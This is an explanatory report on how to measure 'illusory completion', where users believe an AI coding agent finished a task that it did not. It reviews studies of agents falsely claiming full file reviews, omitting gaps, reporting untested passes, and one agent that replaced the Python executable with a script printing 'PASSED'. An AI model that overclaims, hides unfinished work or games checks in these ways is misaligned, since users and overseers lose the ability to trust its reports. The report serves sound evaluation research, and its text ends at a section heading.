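# Measuring illusory task completion when users work with AI coding agents

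## What has to be measured: work done, work reported and work believed done

Illusory completion occurs when a user believes an AI coding agent has finished a programming task, but the work does not meet a standard for completion set beforehand. Measuring how often this happens requires three separate facts about each task: what the agent achieved, what it told the user it had achieved, and what the user believed. People merge, deploy and build on work they think is complete, so a mistaken belief can affect a lot of later work before anyone notices it.

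A coding agent is an AI system, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, that edits files, runs commands and tests, and carries a programming task through several steps by itself. Older code-completion tools suggest a few lines as the programmer types, which the programmer accepts, changes or rejects. An agent takes a goal, plans the changes, makes them and keeps trying until it has something that appears to work, which leaves the developer mostly with oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift from completion tools to agents as a redistribution of work between developer and machine.

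### From request to work report

A session starts with a request in ordinary language. The agent then makes a series of tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file, changing it or running the test suite. The result of each call goes back to the agent's language model, which chooses the next action, and the surrounding software logs every step. When the agent stops, it writes a work report, a message telling the user what it did and what state the task is in. The user may reply with corrections or a new request, and the cycle repeats. In the 20,574 real sessions that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, people using Claude Code wrote a median of five messages per session and people using Cursor wrote a median of three.

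Most of the work happens between those messages. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the agent's closing message with the log in several thousand sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, the claims referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Some of this omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The comparison also leaves out earlier messages, which in longer sessions will have reported some of the work. But about a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. Readers most need to check these claims, and they are the hardest to confirm from a list of actions.

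Users could open the log or read the changed code, and some do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. One read and approved every line of code meant for serious use, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Few watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, the developers tended to treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, assume the agent had followed its plan, and skim its summaries. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, which may be why close monitoring seemed unnecessary to them.

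The 12 students and professionals in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews gave similar accounts. One would ask for a feature, check a few functions and carry on without reading the code. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Users like these judge whether a task is finished from the work report, a test result and whatever part of the product they happen to try.

### One task, three answers

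Suppose that a user runs an invoicing website and asks a coding agent to add a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet file. Before the agent starts, the user writes down five requirements:

1. The button appears on the invoices page.
2. The file contains only invoices that the logged-in person may see.
3. The file respects the date filter on the page.
4. A customer name with a comma in it stays in one column.
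5. The file contains every matching invoice, however many there are.

The agent builds the export on an existing function that returns at most 100 invoices at a time, and the new code fetches only the first batch. The export meets the first four requirements but fails the fifth for any customer with more than 100 invoices. The agent tests its work on 20 sample invoices, and the tests pass. It reports, "Done. The export includes all matching invoices, and all tests pass." The user clicks the button, gets a file of 30 rows that looks right, and moves on.

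The work done meets four of the five requirements, so the task is unfinished by the user's own standard. The agent reports that the export is complete, and the user believes it. This is illusory completion. It results from a silent defect, which the user will find only by looking for it because the visible checks still pass.

Any one of the three quantities could have differed while the other two stayed the same. If the code had fetched every batch, the same report would have been true and the same belief correct. If the agent had added that the export stops at 100 invoices, and the user had skimmed past that sentence, the report would have been accurate, but the code would still have been faulty and the user still mistaken. If the user had tried the export on a customer with 140 invoices and counted the rows, they would have realized it was incomplete, even with the same code and the same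 false report.

Similar cases occur in real sessions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a user who wanted an agent to update a pull request, a set of changes awaiting acceptance into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the requested update had not happened. The user questioned the report only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

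### How work, report and belief combine

If each quantity can take only two values, finished or unfinished, there are eight combinations. Five of them matter most for measurement.

| Combination | Actual state of the task | State given in the report | State the user believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report of unfinished work | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| False report that the user sees through | Unfinished | Finished | Unfinished |
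| False report that the user believes | Unfinished | Finished | Finished |
| True report that the user misreads | Unfinished | Unfinished | Finished |
| Finished work that the user wrongly doubts | Finished | Finished | Unfinished |

The sixth combination is ordinary success, where all three values are "finished". In the other two, the agent reports a finished task as unfinished, and the user either believes the report or notices that the task is finished.

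Illusory completion occurs when a user believes a false report that work is finished, or misreads an accurate report and concludes that unfinished work is done. Counting false reports measures this poorly, because the count includes false reports that users didn't believe and omits accurate ones that they misread. A study also needs to record when users wrongly doubt finished work, although this is not illusory completion. A user who distrusts every report will never falsely believe that a task is finished, but will recheck or redo sound work.

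Some reports don't say whether the work is finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files and used the logs to see which files each agent had read from. When an agent had skipped some files, they classified its report as an admission that the review was partial, an explicit claim that it was complete, or an omission, which neither claimed completeness nor disclosed the gap. An omission contains no false statement, but it can lead the user to assume that the review was complete.

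Agents that admitted their review was partial missed planted defects more often than agents that falsely claimed a full review. The researchers did not count these admissions as misleading, because a user who is told that a review is partial has no reason to assume the files are free of defects. A user can therefore be better informed when an agent describes poor work honestly than when it exaggerates better work.

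### Why each needs its own measure

An agent's errors are in the code or the state of the project, while its false statements are mismatches between its report and what happened. A user's false belief cannot be determined from either the code or the report. Yang and colleagues note that errors and false statements can occur separately, since an agent can describe unfinished work accurately and can misdescribe work that succeeded. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled, and they treat developers' perceptions of such reports as a separate question.

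An overclaim is a statement in a work report that the agent's own record of actions contradicts. As Smyth and colleagues use the idea, identifying an overclaim requires no judgment about the agent's intentions and does not depend on whether the task succeeded. In the invoicing example, "includes all matching invoices" is an overclaim if the agent had opened the function and the limit of 100 was in the text. If the limit was in a settings file that the agent never opened, the sentence would be just as false and misleading, but it would not be an overclaim.

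When these measures are not kept separate, some false reports can go uncounted, as the session logs show. Tang and colleagues labeled faulty code and inaccurate self-reports separately, which distinguishes the agent's error from its false statement. However, they could identify a problem only when the user objected to something in the conversation. Users who believe a false report have no reason to object to it, so the collection captures false reports that users saw through, immediately or later, but misses those that users still believed when the session ended.

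The agent's own estimate of its success is another quantity, and it is easy to mistake for one of the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measured it by having a second agent, running on the same model as the one that wrote the code, estimate how likely each finished change was to work. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the true success rate over 100 tasks was 35%. Such overconfidence may well contribute to optimistic reports, but it does not show what any user believed.

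The work an agent has done does not determine what it will report, which can also depend on the question it is asked. In the April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research recalls that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 often declared large tasks finished when they were not. When asked directly whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically answered at once that it had not.

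Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how thoroughly users think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and fixed the fault. These do not always match either, since participants in the experiment were often highly confident about solutions in which they had missed a silent defect.

Problems with the work, the report and the user's beliefs also have different remedies. A more capable model may make fewer errors while its reports stay just as unreliable. Training an agent to disclose gaps improves its reports, but this helps users only if they read and understand the disclosure. Better review tools may correct a user's beliefs without changing the agent's work. A single combined score would not show which of the three had improved.

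### Believing that the agent saved time

Believing that an agent saved time is different from believing that the task is finished, and a user can be right about one and wrong about the other. The owner of the invoicing website may have saved an afternoon and still have an incomplete export. Another user may get finished work but spend so long prompting and checking that writing the code by hand would have been quicker.

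People misjudge how long work takes with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that simple tasks would take about 43 seconds with AI help, but they took 86. Their predictions for working alone were close to correct. Those were short tasks in a chat window, though the research organisation METR has also reported a gap between perceived and actual speed among experienced programmers. Neither result shows how often people accept unfinished work. Beliefs about time and completion are connected, however, because a user who stops counting time when they accept the work leaves out the hours someone later spends repairing it.

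### Where the term comes from

The phrase "illusory completion" first appeared in this literature in February 2026, with a different meaning. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied search agents, which answer a question by running a series of searches and reading the results. Each question set several conditions, all of which a correct answer had to meet. They used "illusory completion" for cases where the agent itself treats the question as resolved while some conditions remain unverified or violated.

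To detect it, they had another language model keep a ledger recording, for each condition, whether the search results supported it and whether the agent's written reasoning treated it as satisfied. They found four patterns. An agent may assert that a condition holds without evidence, overlook evidence against it, repeat fruitless searches until it gives up, or stop without ever addressing the condition.

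In the user-centred sense, the user, rather than the agent, mistakenly believes that the task is complete. The two beliefs can differ. A coding agent can stop early and treat the job as done while its user immediately sees that something is missing, as happened with the pull request. An agent can also report a gap that its user overlooks. The standard of completion also changes. Ko and colleagues ask whether the agent gathered support for every condition, so a correct answer still counts against the agent if the support is missing. For the user of a coding agent, the task is complete if the work is finished. An export that contains every invoice meets the fifth requirement even if the agent never checked.

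### When the agent improves and the user does not

Illusory completion is hard to measure mainly because its frequency depends on the agent as well as the user. A more capable agent leaves fewer tasks unfinished, which gives the user fewer chances to be wrong. A user who believes every report of success will be wrong on 40 tasks in 100 if the agent leaves 40 unfinished, and on 10 if it leaves 10. The user looks far better calibrated in the second case, even though their judgment is no better. This problem affects any comparison between users in 2025 and users in 2026, because the agents changed in between.

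Better agents may also make the remaining faults harder to see. Redwood Research's essay suggests that AI systems are improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good, especially on work that is hard to check. It describes projects that seemed to be going well but later turned out to have achieved much less. The essay is based on one researcher's experience, mostly with two Anthropic models on unusually difficult tasks, rather than on measurements. If that impression is right, users who check as carefully as before would miss a larger share of the unfinished tasks, even as the number of such tasks falls. These two changes can't be separated using only how often users were wrong, so a study also has to measure how many tasks were unfinished and how visible their faults were.

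## Establishing what the agent actually finished

Before researchers can say that a user was wrong about whether a task was finished, they need a ground truth, which is the best available determination made independently of the user and the work report. They should set the standard for what counts as finished before anyone sees the agent's work. Otherwise, a grader who sees a nearly complete export may decide that the missing rows never mattered, and one who finds a bug may decide that the behavior it breaks was essential.

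### Writing the requirements as separate items

The standard starts as a list in which each item is something an observer could find to be true or false. "The export works" is a poor item because two graders can read it differently. The researchers then choose a check for each item. For the invoicing example, the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Check chosen in advance |
|---|---|
| The button appears on the invoices page | Open the page in a browser after the agent stops |
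| The file contains only invoices the person may see | Log in with a restricted account and compare the file with its permissions |
| The file respects the date filter | Hidden test with invoices just inside and just outside the dates |
| A name with a comma stays in one column | Hidden test with such a name |
| The file contains every matching invoice | Hidden test with 140 invoices that counts the rows |

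A written list can still leave out something that the checks depend on. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, offer a good way to look for such gaps. They imagine competent developers who know the code and have read the specification but not the tests, and ask whether every correct solution these developers might write would pass. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tried something close to this with real people while repairing a widely used set of programming tasks. After rewriting an unclear instruction, they had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write code from the new text alone. They kept the new wording only if that code passed the hidden tests.

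Researchers also have to decide how to score an agent that meets only some of the requirements. The simplest rule counts a task as finished only if every requirement is met, but this treats a misplaced comma as seriously as a leak of other customers' invoices. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a graded rule that the freelance marketplace Upwork used in a benchmark of 322 real client jobs. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and labeled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. If the agent missed any critical criterion, the job could not count as complete.

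Whatever rule a study uses, recording each item separately lets researchers recompute the verdict under a stricter or looser one. Splitting up the criteria does not necessarily improve automated grading, though. The research organisation RAND compared several ways of having language models grade work against a rubric, and grading the criteria separately consistently did worse than giving the model the whole rubric at once.

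### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are ones the agent never sees, which researchers run after it has stopped. They are easy to repeat, the same tests can be run on every agent, and a persuasive work report doesn't affect the results. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes its tests and every other solution fails. In practice, tests reject some solutions that satisfy the instruction and accept some that don't.

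Correct work can fail when a test checks a detail that nobody asked for. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that ask agents to fix real problems in open-source projects. Their tests come from the change that originally fixed each problem and were written to confirm that one solution. The specification for one task requires only that a date-selection form not crash when someone enters an enormous year, but the test passes only if the code returns the exact text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for such tests, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro. They then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 failed agent solutions, 61% of which now passed. Some of those were probably still wrong, because forced loosening also let 29% of failed solutions pass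 on tasks that neither model had flagged.

Unfinished work can also pass tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for Verified, partly by generating plausible but wrong solutions and adding tests that those solutions would fail. About one in five of the leading agents' solutions that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Dan and colleagues found a caching task whose tests covered only the error cases. An agent could have passed with one function that never found anything and another that did nothing.

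Two kinds of grading error distort a study of illusory completion in opposite ways. If unfinished work passes, the researchers record the user's false belief as correct, and if correct work fails, they record a sound belief as an illusion. The first error is probably more damaging, because the silent defects that hidden tests miss are also the kind that users miss.

Researchers can look for both errors before they run a study. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a large training set for coding agents, in which no test could be ruled faulty on judgment alone. To show that a test was too strict, a model had to write a working alternative solution that failed it, though whether the alternative was reasonable remained a matter of judgment. Repairs take a lot of labor. When Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench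 Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on suspected faults. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained, which leaves very few unfinished tasks for a user to be wrong about. A study of users with current agents will need harder tasks or a supply of known faults.

### Inspecting the final state

Some requirements concern the state of the world after the agent stops, and tests of the code may not check them. For example, when the agent uploaded its work to the wrong repository, the problem was visible only in the pull request. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports a user study in which a web-browsing agent was ordering a pizza. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

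Inspection needs little interpretation, but it covers only the places where the inspector looks. Someone who opens the invoicing export for a small customer and sees 30 correct rows could miss an error that affects only larger customers. Results can also be misleading when the inspector checks them on the agent's machine. Dan and colleagues found that when they ran tests in the environment the agent had just used, it could pass without editing any source file by replacing the Python executable with a script that printed "PASSED". They now extract the agent's code changes, apply them to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there. The fresh copy contains only the code, so researchers still have to check uploads, database changes and settings where the agent left them.

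### Expert review and the METR study

Experts can notice problems nobody thought to test for, such as a fix that removes one symptom but not its cause. But expert review is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. The best-known study comparing expert verdicts with tests is METR (2026), which followed up a smaller comparison on 18 tasks by METR (2025).

For the 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. For each contribution, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason, and rated how far it had progressed towards being acceptable.

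METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that the same projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these but rated the average one as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over final details on which maintainers disagree. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. Test scores were on average about 24 percentage points higher than acceptance rates after this adjustment, and about 35 points higher without it. Roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

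The adjustment assumes that maintainers hold AI-written and human work to the same standard, but they may have recognised some of the human solutions. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every contribution that failed the tests. When it checked 27 issues, it found only 1 where the tests had wrongly rejected valid work. That is reassuring, but with so few issues the true rate could be nearly one in five, and Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that strict tests are common in this benchmark. If some failing contributions were acceptable, the real gap would be smaller.

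A larger problem for anyone measuring completion is that maintainers reject work for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is finished. METR sorted the main reasons into three groups:

- **Core functionality:** the change does not solve the reported problem, or has bugs of its own.
- **Breaks other code:** the change damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, or does not follow the project's standards.

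Work in the first group is unfinished by almost any standard. Work in the second group is unfinished if the requirements include keeping existing features working, as they nearly always should. Work in the third group may do everything the user asked for. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing solutions. The main change with Claude 4 Opus was that fewer solutions failed the tests and more failed on quality alone. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

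Part of the 24-point gap reflects style, and the maintainers may have missed some real faults because they couldn't run the project's automated checks, so the gap is not a rate of unfinished work. METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback.

A study can avoid much of this confusion by asking reviewers for separate verdicts on function and style. The FrontierCode benchmark, built by the AI company Cognition, does this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a rubric, written by maintainers, that covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, cleanliness and project conventions. This takes a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the developers who wrote the tasks spent more than 40 hours on each.

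### What reviewers can see

An expert who receives only what the user receives may do little better than the user. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious case of this from work at Meta. Two teams of engineers judged 56 code changes by an AI agent, 36 of which had failed hidden tests. The engineers saw the title, a summary and the changed code, and spent about five minutes on each change. They could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "undecidable".

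One team identified 3 of the 36 failures and the other identified 4. Across both teams, 54% of the ratings given to failed changes were "correct" and 36% were "undecidable". The teams called only 12 and 9 of the 20 passing changes correct, so generosity alone doesn't explain the ratings. A language model given the same material and the outcomes did no better at explaining most of the failures. In the data set aside for validation, it gave no explanation for 12 of the 13 failures, because the code looked right and the fault showed only in the tests.

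Some of these failures may have been correct work that failed an overly strict test, which no reader could have detected. Five minutes is also short for a careful review. But the material, a description and a set of changes, resembles what a user has after a session, and even professional programmers could rarely tell from it that something was wrong. Reviewers who supply ground truth therefore need the full requirements, a working copy of the product, and enough time to try it on awkward cases. They should give their verdict before seeing the work report, or they may repeat its mistakes.

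### Measuring agreement between graders

At least two people should grade a sample of the tasks independently, so that the researchers can see how far the verdicts depend on who gives them. The plain percentage of agreement flatters the graders, because two people who each call most work finished will often agree by luck. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

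κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two Meta teams agreed on 79% of tasks about whether they had missed the outcome, but kappa was only 0.43. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 63% of tasks.

Kappa also depends on which tasks the graders see. Aggarwal and Hu's two models reached a kappa of 0.82 on tasks that earlier evidence had marked as clearly faulty or clearly fine, but only about 0.6 on the full benchmarks, which include borderline cases. A study should therefore measure agreement on a representative sample of its own tasks. Disagreement often comes from a vague requirement, which the researchers can reword before the main study.

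High agreement does not make the verdicts right. The Meta teams agreed on most tasks largely because both missed nearly all the failures.

### Hand-graded work by current models

The agents in METR's study are old by the standards of late 2026. The research group Epoch AI tests newer models on tasks its own staff do regularly, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Graders score the output on the rubric they would apply to an employee. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average.

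A score of 65% counts as a failed task, because Epoch would have sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The items a model misses may also be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who took that result at face value would not have realized that the experiment hadn't really worked.

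*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Many of these tasks are not programming and they come from a single organisation, so the October figure of 65% is not a completion rate for coding agents. The results suggest that near-perfect scores on well-specified coding tasks are weak evidence of performance on open-ended work, where most of the judgment is left to the user. Results also change quickly. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

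### When users change the requirements

In real sessions, people revise what they want as they go. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. Several changed their goal after seeing part or all of the result, for instance by adding dishes after seeing the menu or asking for a different format. The researchers adjusted the scoring standard to match. If a participant changed the plan after the agent had given its final answer, they scored the original and revised tasks separately.

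A study of coding agents can use the same approach by keeping a dated list of requirements. Researchers then score the user's belief against the version in force when the work report arrived, and count anything the user asks for later as a new task. Without dates, a user who correctly judged the first version finished might appear wrong because of a requirement they added an hour later.

Illusory completion is harder to identify when users lower their standards. One participant asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, got five out of six, noticed, and said this was "probably good enough". The participant knew the work missed the original requirement, so this wasn't illusory completion, but it would have been if the participant hadn't noticed the missing recipe. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they record only that the user accepted the work, so they need to ask what the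 user thinks is missing.

Sometimes the requirements are too loose to judge whether the agent finished the task. In a second study, the same researchers planned to mark each answer correct or incorrect, but then realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable response for several tasks. They identified these tasks before analysing the results. Coding studies should allow for this outcome from the start and report how often it occurs, rather than forcing doubtful cases to count as correct or incorrect.

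### Correcting for an imperfect check

If researchers know how often a check goes wrong, they can correct the completion rate for its errors. Suppose that 70% of an agent's runs pass the check. Closer examination of a sample has shown that 95% of finished work passes, and so does 30% of unfinished work. The passing runs are then a mixture of the two. Writing π for the completion rate, the share of tasks actually finished:

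0.70 = 0.95 × π + 0.30 × (1 − π)

π = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 0.62

The agent finished about 62% of its tasks. In 200 runs, that would be 123 finished and 77 unfinished. Of the 140 runs that pass, about 23 are unfinished.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models acting as graders. The correction works equally well for tests or human reviewers. Researchers get the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of runs whose true state they have established by slower, more careful checking. The sample has to include both runs that passed the original check and runs that failed it. Researchers can create some of the unfinished cases by planting defects.

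The corrected completion rate is only as reliable as those error rates. If the 30% came from 6 passes among 20 unfinished runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, which would put the corrected completion rate anywhere from 69% to 42%. With very few cases, the formula can even give impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

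The correction also becomes unstable when finished and unfinished work pass the check at similar rates, because its denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses an alternative that avoids the division. This method starts with the completion rate in the calibration set and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the check's pass rates in the calibration set and the full set.

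Researchers should at least carry the uncertainty through to the final figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for comparisons of scientific peer reviews. The paper randomly redraws both the main sample and the error rates 10,000 times, applies the correction each time, and takes its interval from the spread of results. It also has to assume that the error rates hold for a type of comparison missing from its calibration set.

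That assumption is risky when researchers compare agents. If a newer agent leaves fewer but subtler faults, a larger share of its unfinished work will pass. Suppose 85% of its runs pass. With the old error rates, the corrected completion rate is also about 85%. But if 50% of its unfinished work now passes, rather than 30%, the true rate is 78%. Each agent therefore needs its own calibration set.

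Even a good correction fixes only the overall rate and doesn't identify which passing runs are unfinished. This matters because the unfinished runs that pass the check are also likely to convince users. Suppose that, of the 77 unfinished runs in the example, users believe that all 23 that passed the check are finished, along with 18 of the 54 that failed it. Researchers who looked only at the 54 would conclude that users believed a third of unfinished tasks were finished, when the true share is 41 in 77, or 53%. To measure belief, researchers therefore have to examine at least a random sample of the passing runs as closely as the failures.

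## Checking the agent's report against its record

To find out whether an agent described its work accurately, researchers compare the work report with the log of the agent's actions.

### Splitting a report into claims

Researchers first split the report into claims that can each be true or false independently. "I pushed the fix and all tests pass" contains two. They then look for the actions and outputs relevant to each claim. This evidence must concern the same object as the claim, in the same version and under the same conditions. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it came from the version running before the fix.

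The researchers then label each claim. A claim is supported if the log shows the action or result and covers everything the claim covers. It is contradicted if the log shows something incompatible with it, and unsupported if it goes further than anything in the log. The report on the invoicing export ("Done. The export includes all matching invoices, and all tests pass") divides like this:

| Claim | What the log contains | Label |
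|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | A run on 20 sample invoices after the last edit, with no failures | Supported |
| The export includes all matching invoices | The text of the older function, including its limit of 100 | Contradicted |
| The same claim, if the limit was in a settings file the agent never opened | Only the test on 20 invoices | Unsupported |
| Done | The same evidence as for "all matching invoices" | The same label as that claim |

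Yang and colleagues call a claim "unfaithful" if the log contradicts it or doesn't support it. This category is broader than overclaims, which include only claims the log contradicts. They don't count a claim as unfaithful just because a test is missing. For example, a logged edit is enough to support an agent's claim that it added a button. When the evidence itself is missing, they leave the claim unresolved, as they did with 56 of 395 disputed claims.

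A report can mislead even if every claim in it is supported. Smyth and colleagues describe a code review in which the model GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". The model had done so, but it had opened only 136 of them and did not disclose that it had left the other 85 unopened. Checking each claim would not reveal this omission, so researchers also have to identify each unfinished requirement and check whether the report discloses it.

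The labels don't depend on whether the task succeeded. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly created and saved four to-do files but falsely reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. In one of Smyth and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 had to vet 240 mathematical proofs. It read 74 of them line by line and missed one of three planted errors, but it was honest that its review was incomplete, telling the user that 113 unread proofs were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

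Labeling can easily go wrong, especially when a language model does it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched claims to actions with simple rules where they could, for example by searching the log for a file the claim named, and gave the remaining claims to a model. They then labeled 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's labels, and found support for 36% of them, while the model had found support for 67%. Agreement was low (kappa = 0.185), and most of the model's errors favored the agent. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. In one session they checked, the agent had searched the test files without running them, then reported that all tests passed.

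### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by concentrating on a claim that software can largely check: that the agent read every file in a review. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, appeared in September 2026. It has five scenarios, each with one to four planted defects:

- A security audit of a billing service, with 100 files. In one defect, the service stores full payment card numbers and returns them to callers.
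- An infrastructure review, also with 100 files, where someone has switched off the response to a fraud alarm.
- A release check on a payments service, with 221 files. One function checks permission for only the first account in a batch.
- A review of 240 mathematical proofs, three of which contain an incorrect step.
- A sprint-planning brief, which turns 519 documents about a software team's backlog into a plan. One document reveals a backup job that reports success while failing.

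Every collection fits within the amount of text each proprietary model can process at once, so those agents could have read everything. The researchers also checked each defect beforehand by giving a model only the relevant files. The model had to report the defect, and had to report nothing once the researchers removed it.

They tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini models, each running in its developer's command-line tool. The other four were open-weight models running in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

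The coverage rule is lenient. A file counts as touched if the agent's tools returned even one line that appears in no other file. Seeing the file's name or compiling it does not count. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the review counted as complete. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Under a stricter rule, more reviews would therefore count as incomplete, and probably more claims as false.

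Software determined which files each agent had touched. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified the report by whether it disclosed that files were left untouched, failed to mention this or falsely claimed a complete review.

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Agent admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |
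| Agent omitted the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Agent falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Grok-4.6 misled mostly by omission. It explicitly claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 100 runs but did not disclose the gap in 54.

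Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Much of the difference comes from skipping files, not from the false claim itself, because agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 2% of the time when they had not. The rates also pool scenarios of unequal difficulty. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed many defects partly because these admissions were especially common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot.

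Even a true report of full coverage is weak assurance that an agent found every defect, since agents that touched every file still missed about a third of them. In some runs, a model asked to sign off on a single faulty proof restated the faulty step correctly and then certified the proof. It had apparently matched the proof to a familiar argument instead of checking the steps as written.

### Does delegation help?

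Some agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which do the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps, using six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. Half of the prompts required delegation and half prohibited it.

Delegation made the reviews better. The average share of files touched rose from 87% to 97%, the share of defects reported rose from 50% to 70%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

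That rise can give the wrong impression of what users would experience. Across all 600 runs in each condition, misleading reports fell from 276 (46%) to 183 (about 31%). Someone who always delegated would receive fewer misleading reports but would be less likely to be warned when a review was incomplete. A study that gives only one of these rates can make the change look like an improvement or a decline, depending on which rate it gives.

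When a review remains incomplete after delegation, the false statement may also have come from a subagent. If a subagent skips files and says it read them, the main agent may pass this on without having seen anything that contradicts it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. The researchers pooled the main agent's log with those of its subagents, so to find the source of a false statement, a study would have to check each subagent's report against that subagent's own log.

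### How far the rates generalize

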